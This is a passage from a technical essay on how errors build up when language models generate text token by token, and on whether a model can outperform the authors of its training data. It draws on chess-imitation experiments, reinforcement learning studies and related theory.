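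Recovery makes an even larger difference. Suppose that at each token, a model has a 1% chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 10% chance of returning if it is off track. The share of time it spends off track then levels off at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 9%. This invented example shows that the formula's conclusion depends on its assumptions as much as on the error rate.

Some recent theory still assumes that a model can't recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text in a way that means later tokens can never reduce it. This suits a task such as copying a serial number, where a wrong digit stays wrong. But someone writing a proof can correct an earlier mistake and still reach a valid conclusion.

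The usual criticism also assumes that the model predicts well when the preceding text is real. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue that on certain kinds of task, training on real preceding text does not produce an accurate next-token predictor. A bad long answer is therefore not enough to show that small errors have built up, because the model may never have learned the task.

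### When length does no harm

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning with the log loss can avoid the growth in error altogether. Their result concerns the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of whole documents,

$$D_H^2(P, q) = \sum_x \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{q(x)}\right)^2$$

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 2 when they have no document in common. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies among which training can choose, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in it, $n$ the number of documents in the training data, and $\delta$ the probability that we allow for an unlucky sample. If $\Pi$ contains the target $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the trained model $q$ satisfies

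$$D_H^2(P, q) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with a natural logarithm. The horizon does not appear in the formula. If the logarithm is 1,000 and there are a million documents, the squared distance is at most 0.002, whether the documents have 100 tokens or 100,000. For any way of scoring documents from 0 to 1, the model's average score is then at most $\sqrt{0.002} \approx 0.045$ below that of its source.

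Small differences in the probabilities of single tokens add up over a document, but the excess loss per token can be smaller when the training documents are longer. If the excess stayed at 0.001 bits per token, it would total 1 bit over 1,000 tokens and 10 bits over 10,000. But a million documents of 10,000 tokens contain ten times as much training text as a million documents of 1,000 tokens, and a model that uses the same parameters at every position can learn from all of it.

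The proof is easiest to follow when the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state. Until the learner and the demonstrator first disagree, they go through the same states, so the probability that they disagree at least once is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Drift has to begin with a disagreement, so a learner that rarely disagrees anywhere along the demonstrator's route will also rarely drift when it acts on its own. The older analysis measured the disagreement rate per step and then multiplied by $H$ to allow for drift. Foster and colleagues measure disagreement over the whole route, so they do not need this factor.

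The guarantees are weaker for demonstrators that choose at random, which is the relevant case for text because it has several reasonable continuations. If reward can accumulate at every step, the number of demonstrations a learner needs may grow with $H^2$, even if it can consult the demonstrator as DAgger does. If each document instead gets a single score between 0 and 1, the guarantee still does not depend on length.

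The bound is also more informative about how error changes with length than about how large the error is in a large model. A billion parameters stored in 16 bits each have up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so the logarithm in the bound is about 11 billion. With ten billion documents, the bound would be about 2.2, but the distance can never exceed 2. Counting every setting is a crude way to measure a model's complexity. Foster and colleagues extend the result to finer measures, but nobody has shown that these give a useful number for a real language model.

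The researchers tested this by training one network to imitate another of the same design, which guaranteed that the imitator could represent its target. One imitator learned to make a simulated stick figure walk, and another learned to play the Atari game BeamRider. The researchers varied the length of the runs from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not count for more. As runs got longer, the walker's shortfall relative to its demonstrator stayed about the same, and the Atari player's shrank slightly. In a simple driving game, performance got slightly worse with length.

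The experiment closest to language modelling had the least favourable result. A small GPT-2 transformer learned from another to complete strings of round, square and curly brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the imitator fell further short of the demonstrator as the number of brackets it had to write increased. Foster and colleagues explain that longer strings require a more complicated policy, so $\log|\Pi|$ has to grow. They found that a measure based on the size of the demonstrator's weights also grew with length. This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but it makes the theorem less reassuring about text, because writing a coherent book also takes more than repeating the steps for writing a paragraph.

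### When the model cannot match the target

The guarantee does not cover misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues describe misspecified cases in which the best available model has a squared Hellinger distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the target, but training with the log loss on documents of $H$ tokens returns a model whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a constant maximum. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001, the trained model's squared distance is of order 0.1 for documents of 1,000 tokens and of order 1 for documents of 10,000. More data does not help, because the worse model has the lower log loss.

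Comparing two models shows how this can happen. Suppose every document has 1,000 tokens and one document in 10,000 uses a rare notation. Model A matches ordinary documents exactly but loses an extra bit per token on documents in the rare notation. Its average extra loss is 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1 bits per document. Model B writes garbage in 6% of its documents and otherwise matches the source. It therefore gives every real document 94% of the correct probability, so its extra loss is $-\log_2 0.94 \approx 0.09$ bits per document, slightly less than Model A's.

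B has a lower log loss than A, although A would spoil only about one document in 10,000. If the documents were ten times as long, A's extra loss would be 1 bit, and a model that spoiled almost half of its documents would have a lower loss than A. A real network has a vast number of possible settings, some of which would probably be better than both A and B. The example shows that the lowest loss does not guarantee the best text, but it does not show that training usually leads to such a bad choice.

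In principle, a learner can avoid the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues use a statistical method called the $\rho$-estimator, which compares models in pairs on whole documents and picks the one that does best in its worst comparison. The log loss has no upper limit for a single document, but the $\rho$-estimator limits each document's influence, so a model can't lose because of a few documents that it predicts extremely badly. However long the documents are, the chosen model's error stays within a constant factor of the best available model's error, plus a term that shrinks to zero as the data grows. But the method has to search for a model and its strongest rival at the same time, which is impractical for a large network.

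Replacing the log loss with another per-token loss does not guarantee an error close to the best available. For any method that fits a model one step at a time, Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a case in which its error is larger than the best available error by a factor proportional to $H$, the number of tokens. But the best available error in this construction is $2^{-H}$. With 100 tokens, even a hundred times that is less than $10^{-28}$, which is negligible. The construction also uses separate parameters for each position, whereas a transformer shares its parameters across positions. The theorem therefore limits what anyone can prove for all cases, but it is weak evidence about how quickly text from a real model gets worse.

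Other efficient algorithms also face a limit. Rohatgi and colleagues examined a simplified language model in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only their weights. They proved that no algorithm with a practical running time can make the factor grow more slowly than every power of $H$, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is as hard as experts believe. This doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also found an algorithm that learns in blocks of $K$ tokens and reduces the factor to about $H/K$, but the data and computation it needs grow steeply with $K$.

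They doubt that their measure of misspecification is meaningful for pretraining. A model might write well yet differ measurably from the corpus in almost every long document, perhaps because it uses one common word slightly too often. Its squared Hellinger distance from the corpus would then be large, and a bound that multiplies this distance by $H$ would be uninformative.

### Passages that no simple test can tell apart

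One alternative, used in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025), is to require only that the model's text pass certain tests. Each test takes some real text and a $k$-token continuation as input, and outputs yes or no. A test might check whether the brackets close or whether a calculation is correct. A model is $\varepsilon$-indistinguishable from the corpus if, for every test up to a given size, the rate of yes outputs on the model's continuations differs from the rate on real ones by at most $\varepsilon$.

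They prove that a network with a low enough next-token loss has this property, even if nobody knows what the tests are. If some test could detect a difference of $\alpha$, a somewhat larger network could incorporate that test, give less probability to the passages that fail it, and reduce the loss by at least $\alpha^2/4k$ nats per token. So if no network of that larger size can reduce the loss by that much, no such test exists. The developer can compare a randomly chosen size with the next size up, and with probability at least 0.9 these two sizes are enough.

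Suppose a test flags 5 percentage points more of a model's 50-token passages than of real ones. The guaranteed improvement is then only $0.05^2/200$, or 0.0000125 nats per token, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the Chinchilla model's estimated loss per token. A model could therefore have a noticeable fault over 50 tokens that barely affects its training loss, and the theorem is useful only if training removes differences this small.

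This result only requires the model to pass the tests, whereas Foster and colleagues' result requires it to be able to match the corpus exactly. The model's size can grow with the size of the tests. The required size does not depend on the document's length, but for tests of a fixed size it can grow with the cube of $k$.

The theorem is also limited to recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and does not cover transformers. It assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, and does not establish how much data this would take. The network's running time may grow exponentially with $k$. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some text, such as a number followed by its prime factors, which are easy to check but hard to find.

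Each passage also begins after real text. The theorem therefore rules out detectable drift over the first $k$ tokens the model writes, but does not cover a passage that follows thousands of the model's own tokens. It would cover a whole generated document only if $k$ were at least the document's length in tokens.

### Measurements of exposure bias

Researchers were concerned about exposure bias well before the current models. *Beyond Exponential Decay* traces the formal statement of the problem to Bengio and colleagues in 2015. In 2022, Arora and colleagues introduced a measure called excess accumulated error, which *DistillLens* (2026) uses in a version that a later group modified. It applies when a smaller model, the student, learns to copy a larger one, the teacher, because the teacher's probabilities are known for every context. The measure compares the student's total error over $l$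 tokens of its own text, $R(l)$, with what the total would be if the error rate $\varepsilon(l)$ were the same as on contexts that the student did not write:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{R(l) - l\,\varepsilon(l)}{l\,\varepsilon(l)} \times 100\%$$

Suppose a student's error is 0.1 nats per token when it continues text it did not write, and 13 nats in total over 100 tokens of its own text. Without exposure bias, the total would be 10 nats, so the excess is 30%. If the excess were zero, errors would add up but would not make later errors worse.

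*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured a similar gap in a student model that processes both images and text. The researchers used 1,000 held-out examples with responses longer than 100 tokens. They added up the student's divergence from its teacher, first with the reference response as context and then with the student's own response. The gap between the two totals grew with response length. The widening gap fits the theory of misspecification, since a small student usually cannot reproduce its teacher exactly. But the gap would also widen if errors occurred at a higher constant rate in the student's own text.

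The size of the effect also depends on what the tokens represent. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites experimental evidence that exposure bias may not matter much for text, but found a considerable drop in quality when a model generated sound from its own earlier tokens. The audio model predicted several tokens at each step, which raised the chance that at least one was wrong.

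Tests of recent language models on long, simple tasks have also found a clear effect in text. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their context contains their own earlier ones, which it calls self-conditioning. One possible reason is that a model treats its own mistakes as evidence about the kind of text it is continuing. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the models had to look up numbers in a dictionary and keep a running total, which requires no planning. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. Self-conditioning occurred in models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models used a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering.

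In another experiment from the same study, Gemma3 12B was given only the most recent turns of the task. Its performance improved significantly as the researchers shortened this window, which is good evidence that the earlier errors caused some of the drop in performance. This remedy works only when the model does not need the older text. Prompting models to check their own work did not fully remove the effect.

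*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* found that when models only had to add one to a counter at each step and write down the result, the count was more robust than the running total in the earlier study. It attributes this to the earlier task also requiring a lookup and a two-digit addition at every turn. If this is right, length alone does not cause the decline, and how quickly errors build up depends on how hard each step is.

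### Noticing a mistake

Whether errors build up also depends on how often a model corrects them. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by having a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution to a maths problem. A second model then inserted an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15, and the first model continued as though it had written the altered text itself. Models could recover within the same answer. This contradicts the assumption that an error is always permanent, at least for errors inserted by another model.

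Models appear to be worse at catching their own errors than errors from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models fail to correct errors in their own output even when they can correct the same kind of error from an external source. On one set of school maths problems, models produced 179.5% more expressions that signal a correction after external errors than after their own, and on a second set of problems they produced 73.6% more. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" to a model's output could prompt it to correct itself, which suggests that the models had the ability but didn't normally use it. The researchers attribute this to post-training data that contains few examples of people correcting themselves.

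In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to correct their own errors by inserting artificial ones into chains of reasoning. They trained the models to recognise and correct these errors, but not to produce them. This method is similar to Pomerleau's use of shifted camera images, but it did not significantly improve performance, even on simple tasks. When a model noticed its own error, it often repeated the same mistake in its correction. The researchers found that the artificial errors differed too much from those the models made.

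This strongly supports the idea behind DAgger, which is to train the learner in the situations it gets itself into. Wu and colleagues suggest that it also helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own output, succeeds. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) describes a method that stays closer to imitation. It keeps a faulty beginning of a solution as fixed context and trains the model only on a corrected continuation, so the model learns to recover from the fault without learning to repeat it.

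### What long tasks show

If LeCun's formula held with a fixed error rate of 1%, no model could complete a long task. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and that METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

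Suppose such a task takes 10,000 tokens, which is probably a low estimate. To have a 50% chance of success without any recovery, a model would need a fatal error probability below 0.00007 per token. So either fatal errors are much rarer than 1% or models recover from many of their errors, and probably both. This is strong evidence against the claim that generating text one token at a time must fail over long stretches.

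METR's results on long tasks are much weaker evidence about pretraining than about the finished models. The models that complete these tasks have also been through reinforcement learning, which gives them practice in continuing their own text. They can run a program and read the error message, which shows them some of their mistakes, and many reason at length before they act. As *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* notes, METR's measure applies to whole tasks, so it does not show how often the model goes wrong at each step.

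A better test of pretraining would use a base model at temperature 1, without tools, and compare its text with human text at increasing distances from the last human-written token. Kang and colleagues compared base models with people, but only one conversational turn at a time, which is too short for much drift.

### How likely each reading makes misspecification

The reading we choose affects how hard we expect it to be for a network to match the corpus distribution, and so whether we expect Foster and colleagues' theorem or Rohatgi and colleagues' to be the better guide. It doesn't affect whether the network can match the distribution.

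Misspecification seems least likely if the target is a human author. One person's habits, knowledge and style are limited, and a network large enough to imitate millions of people might have ample capacity to imitate one of them. But this argument is only about capacity, and doesn't account for the extra time a person can spend on a difficult passage.

A population of authors is harder to match than a single author, because the model also has to infer who is writing and store information about every author. The match is likely to be worst for rare authors. Errors are also most likely to build up in a long document by a rare author, because the model's own text may soon resemble a more common author's.

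If the target is the whole process behind the text, misspecification is practically certain. To match it exactly, the model would have to factorise large numbers and give the right probabilities for the results of experiments it has only read about. Strictly, the same is true on every other reading of the target, because real corpora contain such text, but it is more obvious on this one.

But an unavoidable error doesn't always lead to more errors. If a model gets one line wrong in a list of large numbers and their prime factors, it can start the next line with a new number and is no less likely to factorise that one correctly. A wrong result in the middle of a proof is more serious because every later step may depend on it.

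Machine-written text could make the target easier to match. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the learner could represent its demonstrator exactly because both were networks of the same design. Training a model on text from an earlier model of similar size is closer to this situation than training it on human text. The new model may still be unable to match the earlier one if the earlier one was much larger, or if it rewrote source documents that the new model does not see.

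## Can the model become better than the people who wrote its data?

Errors that build up make a model worse than its sources, but a model can also do better than the people who wrote its data, in two senses. It may predict text better than people can, or it may be better than the writers at whatever they were trying to do. One doesn't imply the other, since a program that imitates weak chess players is more accurate if it predicts their blunders but wins more games if it avoids them.

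### Predicting text better than people

Language models overtook people at predicting text years ago. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) showed 60 people the beginnings of passages from web pages and had them guess the next token. After each guess, the players saw the real token and guessed again. Across 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and GPT-Neo-125M, with less than a thousandth as many parameters, scored higher than every player. Practice did not help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

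Part of the gap may exist because people don't know how a model's vocabulary splits words into tokens. Counting only tokens that were whole words shrank the gap considerably.

Counting correct guesses also doesn't measure log loss, and nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens. In a second game, 54 people therefore saw two candidate tokens, one real and one written by a small model, and gave the odds that each was the real one. Enough of these ratios determine the probability a player gives the real token. Suppose a player thinks only three tokens are possible and rates the real one twice as likely as each of the others. Relative to the real token, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so the player gave the real token a probability of 1/2. By this estimate, people had a higher loss than GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The estimate is rough because players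 had to choose the odds from 11 fixed settings, and some found the scoring hard to understand.

People still wrote more coherent text than GPT-2 did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. Nagarajan and Bachmann add that the models may have predicted text better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good predictor may still be bad at planning.

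As models improved further, their predictions became less like a human reader's. People read unexpected words more slowly, so psycholinguists use a model's log loss on each word, which they call surprisal, to predict how long readers will spend on it. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 13 models from two families on two sets of reading times. In both sets, the models that were better at predicting text gave worse predictions of reading times. The larger models underestimated how long readers would spend on names. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models had memorised sequences that a reader would not know.

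In *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, Oh (2023) varied model size and the amount of training data separately. Most models of a contemporary size matched readers best after about two billion training tokens and then diverged from them. The *K2-Horizon* corpus has about 11,000 times as many tokens. These results are good evidence that a well-trained model does not have a human reader's expectations, but weaker evidence against the view that it copies a human author, because an author, unlike a reader, already knows what she is about to write.

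### Why sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator

Whether a model can do better than the people who wrote its data at what they were trying to do depends first on how we choose its output. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) gives a short proof that plain sampling is not enough when all demonstrators contribute equally in every situation.

Suppose that $k$ chess players supply the data. Let $\pi_i(y \mid x)$ be the probability that player $i$ makes move $y$ in position $x$, and let $r(x, y)$ be the value of that move. The ideal model $q$ is then an equal mixture of the players:

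$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \pi_i(y \mid x)$$

A policy's expected score $R$ adds up the value of each move times its probability, and then averages over positions. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the scores:

$$R(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(\pi_i) \le \max_i R(\pi_i)$$

At temperature 1, even a perfect model of these players is only as good as their average, so it can't beat the best of them.

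Lowering the temperature can make the model better than the players it imitates if they make different mistakes. Suppose that three players each find the best move with probability 0.4 and otherwise each make a different blunder. The average of the three gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each blunder 0.2. At temperature 0.5, we square these numbers and rescale them, which raises the best move to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04) ≈ 0.57. If all three players make the same blunder instead, that blunder has a probability of 0.6, and lowering the temperature makes the best move less likely.

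| Temperature | Best move, three different blunders | Best move, one shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.7% | 1.7% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same thing happens in general. Dividing every probability by the largest one gives the most likely move a value of 1 and the others values below 1. Lowering the temperature raises these values to higher powers, which leaves the 1 unchanged and sends the rest toward 0. The model's score therefore approaches the score of always playing the most likely move. If that score is higher than the best player's, the model also outscores the best player at every temperature below some point.

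Zhang and colleagues compare low-temperature sampling to a majority vote among the demonstrators, but a model can also outperform a single demonstrator if that person's mistakes are random. For example, a player who finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many bad moves would lose to a model that copies them and is sampled at low temperature, because the model would almost always choose the best move.

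### Chess players under a rating cap

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess games from Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters to predict the text of game records one character at a time. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, and others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The training data didn't include the board, a list of rules, or labels for the players' strength.

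Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess engine Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings had been measured separately. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, well above their caps and so above every player in their data. They did not reach this level at temperature 1. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

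Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. The researchers used Stockfish to compare the moves the 1000 model played in 100 games at the lowest temperature with the moves it might have made at temperature 1. Its average chance of winning was 40.0% at the lowest temperature and 37.8% at temperature 1, and it chose Stockfish's favourite move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. In some positions, the chance of winning rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the idea that a weak player often plays sensibly until one blunder, and that different players blunder differently.

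Zhang and colleagues suggest that the 1500 model failed because a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, and found less variety at each higher rating cap. This supports their explanation, but they compared only three datasets, and most middle-game positions occur too rarely to measure. Low variety also doesn't show that players share mistakes, since they may agree because they have all found a good move.

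The proof also doesn't cover most of a chess game. It assumes that all the demonstrators act in the same situations, but after about move 15 nearly every position is new and the data contains only one move for it, so there is no vote to take among players. The network has to treat similar positions alike and, in effect, combine what different players did in them. The experiment shows that a network can do this, which the theorem doesn't establish.

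### From chess moves to written answers

Zhang and colleagues tested several language models on questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answers improved as the temperature fell. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the training data, so the result shows that lowering the temperature removes errors, but not that any model did better than those people.

In text, people can express the same answer in different words, which is a difficulty that mostly doesn't arise in chess. Suppose 60% of authors give the right answer, split evenly among three phrasings, and 40% give the same wrong answer in the same words. The most likely complete answer is then the wrong one, at 40% against 20% for each correct phrasing. One remedy is to sample many answers at a higher temperature, group those that mean the same thing, and pick the largest group.

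Voting of any kind does not help when most people who write about a question share a misconception. Zhang and colleagues also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

### Specialists who write about what they know

The limit on plain sampling applies when every demonstrator contributes equally in every situation. But real authors write mostly about some subjects and not others, so a model can outperform them even at temperature 1.

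Suppose that a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 40% of medical ones, while a doctor does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 65%. If the lawyer wrote 90% of the legal text in the corpus and the doctor 90% of the medical text, the ideal model answers a legal question correctly with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85

and does equally well in medicine. It beats both people by 20 points without any change in temperature. In each subject, it is still slightly worse than the specialist. If the two had written equal amounts about both subjects, the model would score 65%, as they do. And if each had written mainly about the other's subject, it would score only 45%.

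Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that a model which samples from their mixture can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is expert $a$'s expected score on question $x$ and $g(a \mid x)$ is the probability that $a$ wrote the text on that question. In words, each expert must tend to write more where that expert is better. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because if one expert is better at everything, mixing in the other can only lower the score.

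To test this, the researchers built an artificial world of facts about people, places and other things with invented names, so that a pretrained model could not already know the facts. Each simulated expert knew some of the facts, believed false versions of the rest, and wrote paragraphs. The researchers then trained GPT-2 further on these paragraphs and asked it to complete the facts.

In the first experiment, every expert knew a random 20% of the facts. With 100 experts, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but only close to 20% at temperature 1. About 20 experts know any given fact, and the other 80 give varied wrong answers, so the correct answer is usually the most common. Abreu and colleagues call this skill denoising, and it is the same effect as in the chess games.

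In the second experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise, and each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect. Accuracy also rose consistently as experts wrote less about areas they did not know. That rise is the best evidence for selection. High accuracy alone is weaker evidence, because these experts also made their errors independently, so a vote would have removed many of those errors anyway.

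The web probably meets the condition better in some subjects than in others. Most people who write about tax law for a living know something about it, but many people write about nutrition or the causes of inflation without knowing much.

### Facts that no single author knew

A model might also combine facts from different people. Suppose one author knows only who founded a company, and another knows only where that person was born. Neither could say where the company's founder was born, but someone who had read both could.

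Abreu and colleagues studied such questions in a third experiment, with a larger, one-billion-parameter model. The training data contained individual facts from every expert and 80,000 combined facts, each of which a single expert could have worked out. They tested the model on combinations that no single expert could have worked out.

| Method | Accuracy on combinations no expert knew |
|---|---|
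| Shortcuts such as naming the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Model trained on single and combined facts | 34% |
| The same, with more varied phrasing of the single facts | 37% |
| Model that first writes down the linking fact | Over 60% |

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of combined facts in the training data, but individual experts know only so many combinations. Writing down the linking fact, in this case the founder's name, helped most. Some author could answer the question that remains, so the model only has to select the right knowledge.

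This result only weakly supports the hope that a model will connect everything in its corpus. Janus's example of tomatoes in Oslo requires the same kind of combination, and in this experiment a model that answered directly usually failed even when it knew both parts. Abreu and colleagues also note that their scheme leaves out the discovery of new skills. Each of the three routes starts from something that people wrote.

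### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Reinforcement learning could go further, because a program can reward a correct proof or working code even if no one has written it before. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether this training gives a model new abilities or only brings out what the base model could already do.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second view. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, its chance of at least one success is

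$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A high pass@256 therefore shows that a model can reach a solution, though perhaps rarely.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 2,000 competition maths problems with a reward for correct answers. They tested it on those problems and on 821 others.

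| Training | Training problems, 1 try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, 1 try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning was much better than the base model on a single try, but with enough tries the base model solved slightly more problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. The coding results were similar and harder to explain by luck, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

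In mathematics, a wrong argument may well end in the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning on the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved, and judged that five of six had at least one valid solution. They may have been generous, because one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct contains two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out.

The evidence that ability shrinks is also weaker than the evidence that it doesn't grow. One of the six reinforcement learning algorithms compared, Reinforce++, finished slightly ahead of the base model at 256 tries on all three sets of problems.

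In tests by Yue and colleagues, distillation extended what a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. In distillation, a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model no matter how many tries both had.

One reason may be that, with the usual algorithms, a model learns nothing from a problem it always fails. GRPO, the method in the table above, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. When every answer fails, none is above average. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 tries and the group has eight answers, fewer than one group in a thousand contains a success. A curriculum that works up to hard problems through easier ones could help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that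 this can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

### A model with a known past

The dispute is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody knows everything in their training data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by inventing a small language of symbols with rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They pretrained a transformer on sequences that applied one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens.

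They made the harder problems too long to solve in that space one rule at a time, so the model had to find shortcuts. For example, it could replace "bae" with "a" directly, which combines the two rules above. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 tries each. Reinforcement learning produced a model that could solve such problems in 16 tries.

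Early in training, the model improved only at applying the single rules. It then began to find valid shortcuts and reuse them, and these eventually outnumbered single steps.

The researchers also tried a form of imitation called rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy its own successful answers. It improved faster at first but soon levelled off. A successful answer may still contain an invalid step, and the model learns to copy that step too. GRPO also uses failed answers, so it makes the model less likely to repeat steps that occur more often in failed answers than in successful ones.

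The pretraining data still mattered, because shortcuts appeared only if it had contained several shortening steps in a row. A model that had seen about as many shortening steps, but with fewer in a row, did much worse.

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it the individual steps from examples. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems in 16 tries at four increasing levels of difficulty. The model it started from rarely solved any in 1,024 tries. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut that training had never required.

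These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce procedures a model did not use before. They don't show that the trained model can solve problems the base model couldn't solve under any conditions, because the researchers made the problems hard by limiting the space for intermediate steps. With room for a few more steps, the base model might have solved some of them one rule at a time.

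The two sides also mean different things by "ability". A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in the strictest sense of the word, reinforcement learning never adds an ability. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right with probability 0.9. It will complete the solution about once in 38,000 tries. If training raises the probability per step to 0.99, the model will succeed about once in three tries. One could describe this as bringing out something already present, but in practice only the trained model can solve the problem.

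Researchers had not settled this question by mid-2026. In July, *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) still described recent analyses as suggesting that reinforcement learning often sharpens solutions the base model can already reach, but it did not test this.

Even if that is all reinforcement learning does, the trained model can outperform every author in its data. In the example of the three chess players who share a blunder, lowering the temperature makes a copy of them blunder every time because, like a vote, it favors the most common move. A reward for winning would instead raise the probability of the best move, even though the players find it only 40% of the time.

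### What the strongest models show about pretraining

Some models have won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which very few of the people who wrote the corpus could do. A system that starts by imitating people therefore does not have to stay at their level. But as with METR's long tasks, the result comes from finished models, so it does not show how much of the ability came from pretraining.

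Testing base models with many tries per problem, as Yue and colleagues did, would help, but developers rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. Even then, a good result might not come from imitating people, because earlier models wrote part of some corpora. If those models were trained with reinforcement learning, pretraining on their text is partly distillation, and a new base model could pick up abilities they gained from rewards. To find out what imitating people can achieve alone, researchers would need a large model trained only on human text and a measure of how good the people who wrote it were. The chess models meet both conditions, but only for chess.

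## What authors knew that the text does not show

Even a model that outperforms the people who wrote its training data lacks information they had while writing. A biographer, for example, has looked up the dates, and a columnist has already thrown away two drafts. This information affects which words they choose, but the text before those words may not show it.

Let $h$ stand for whatever the author knew. The best prediction from the text alone is an average over the possible values of $h$. This average has the same form as the mixture of authors, but its terms can differ in what one author knew as well as in who was writing.

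### One sentence and 365 dates

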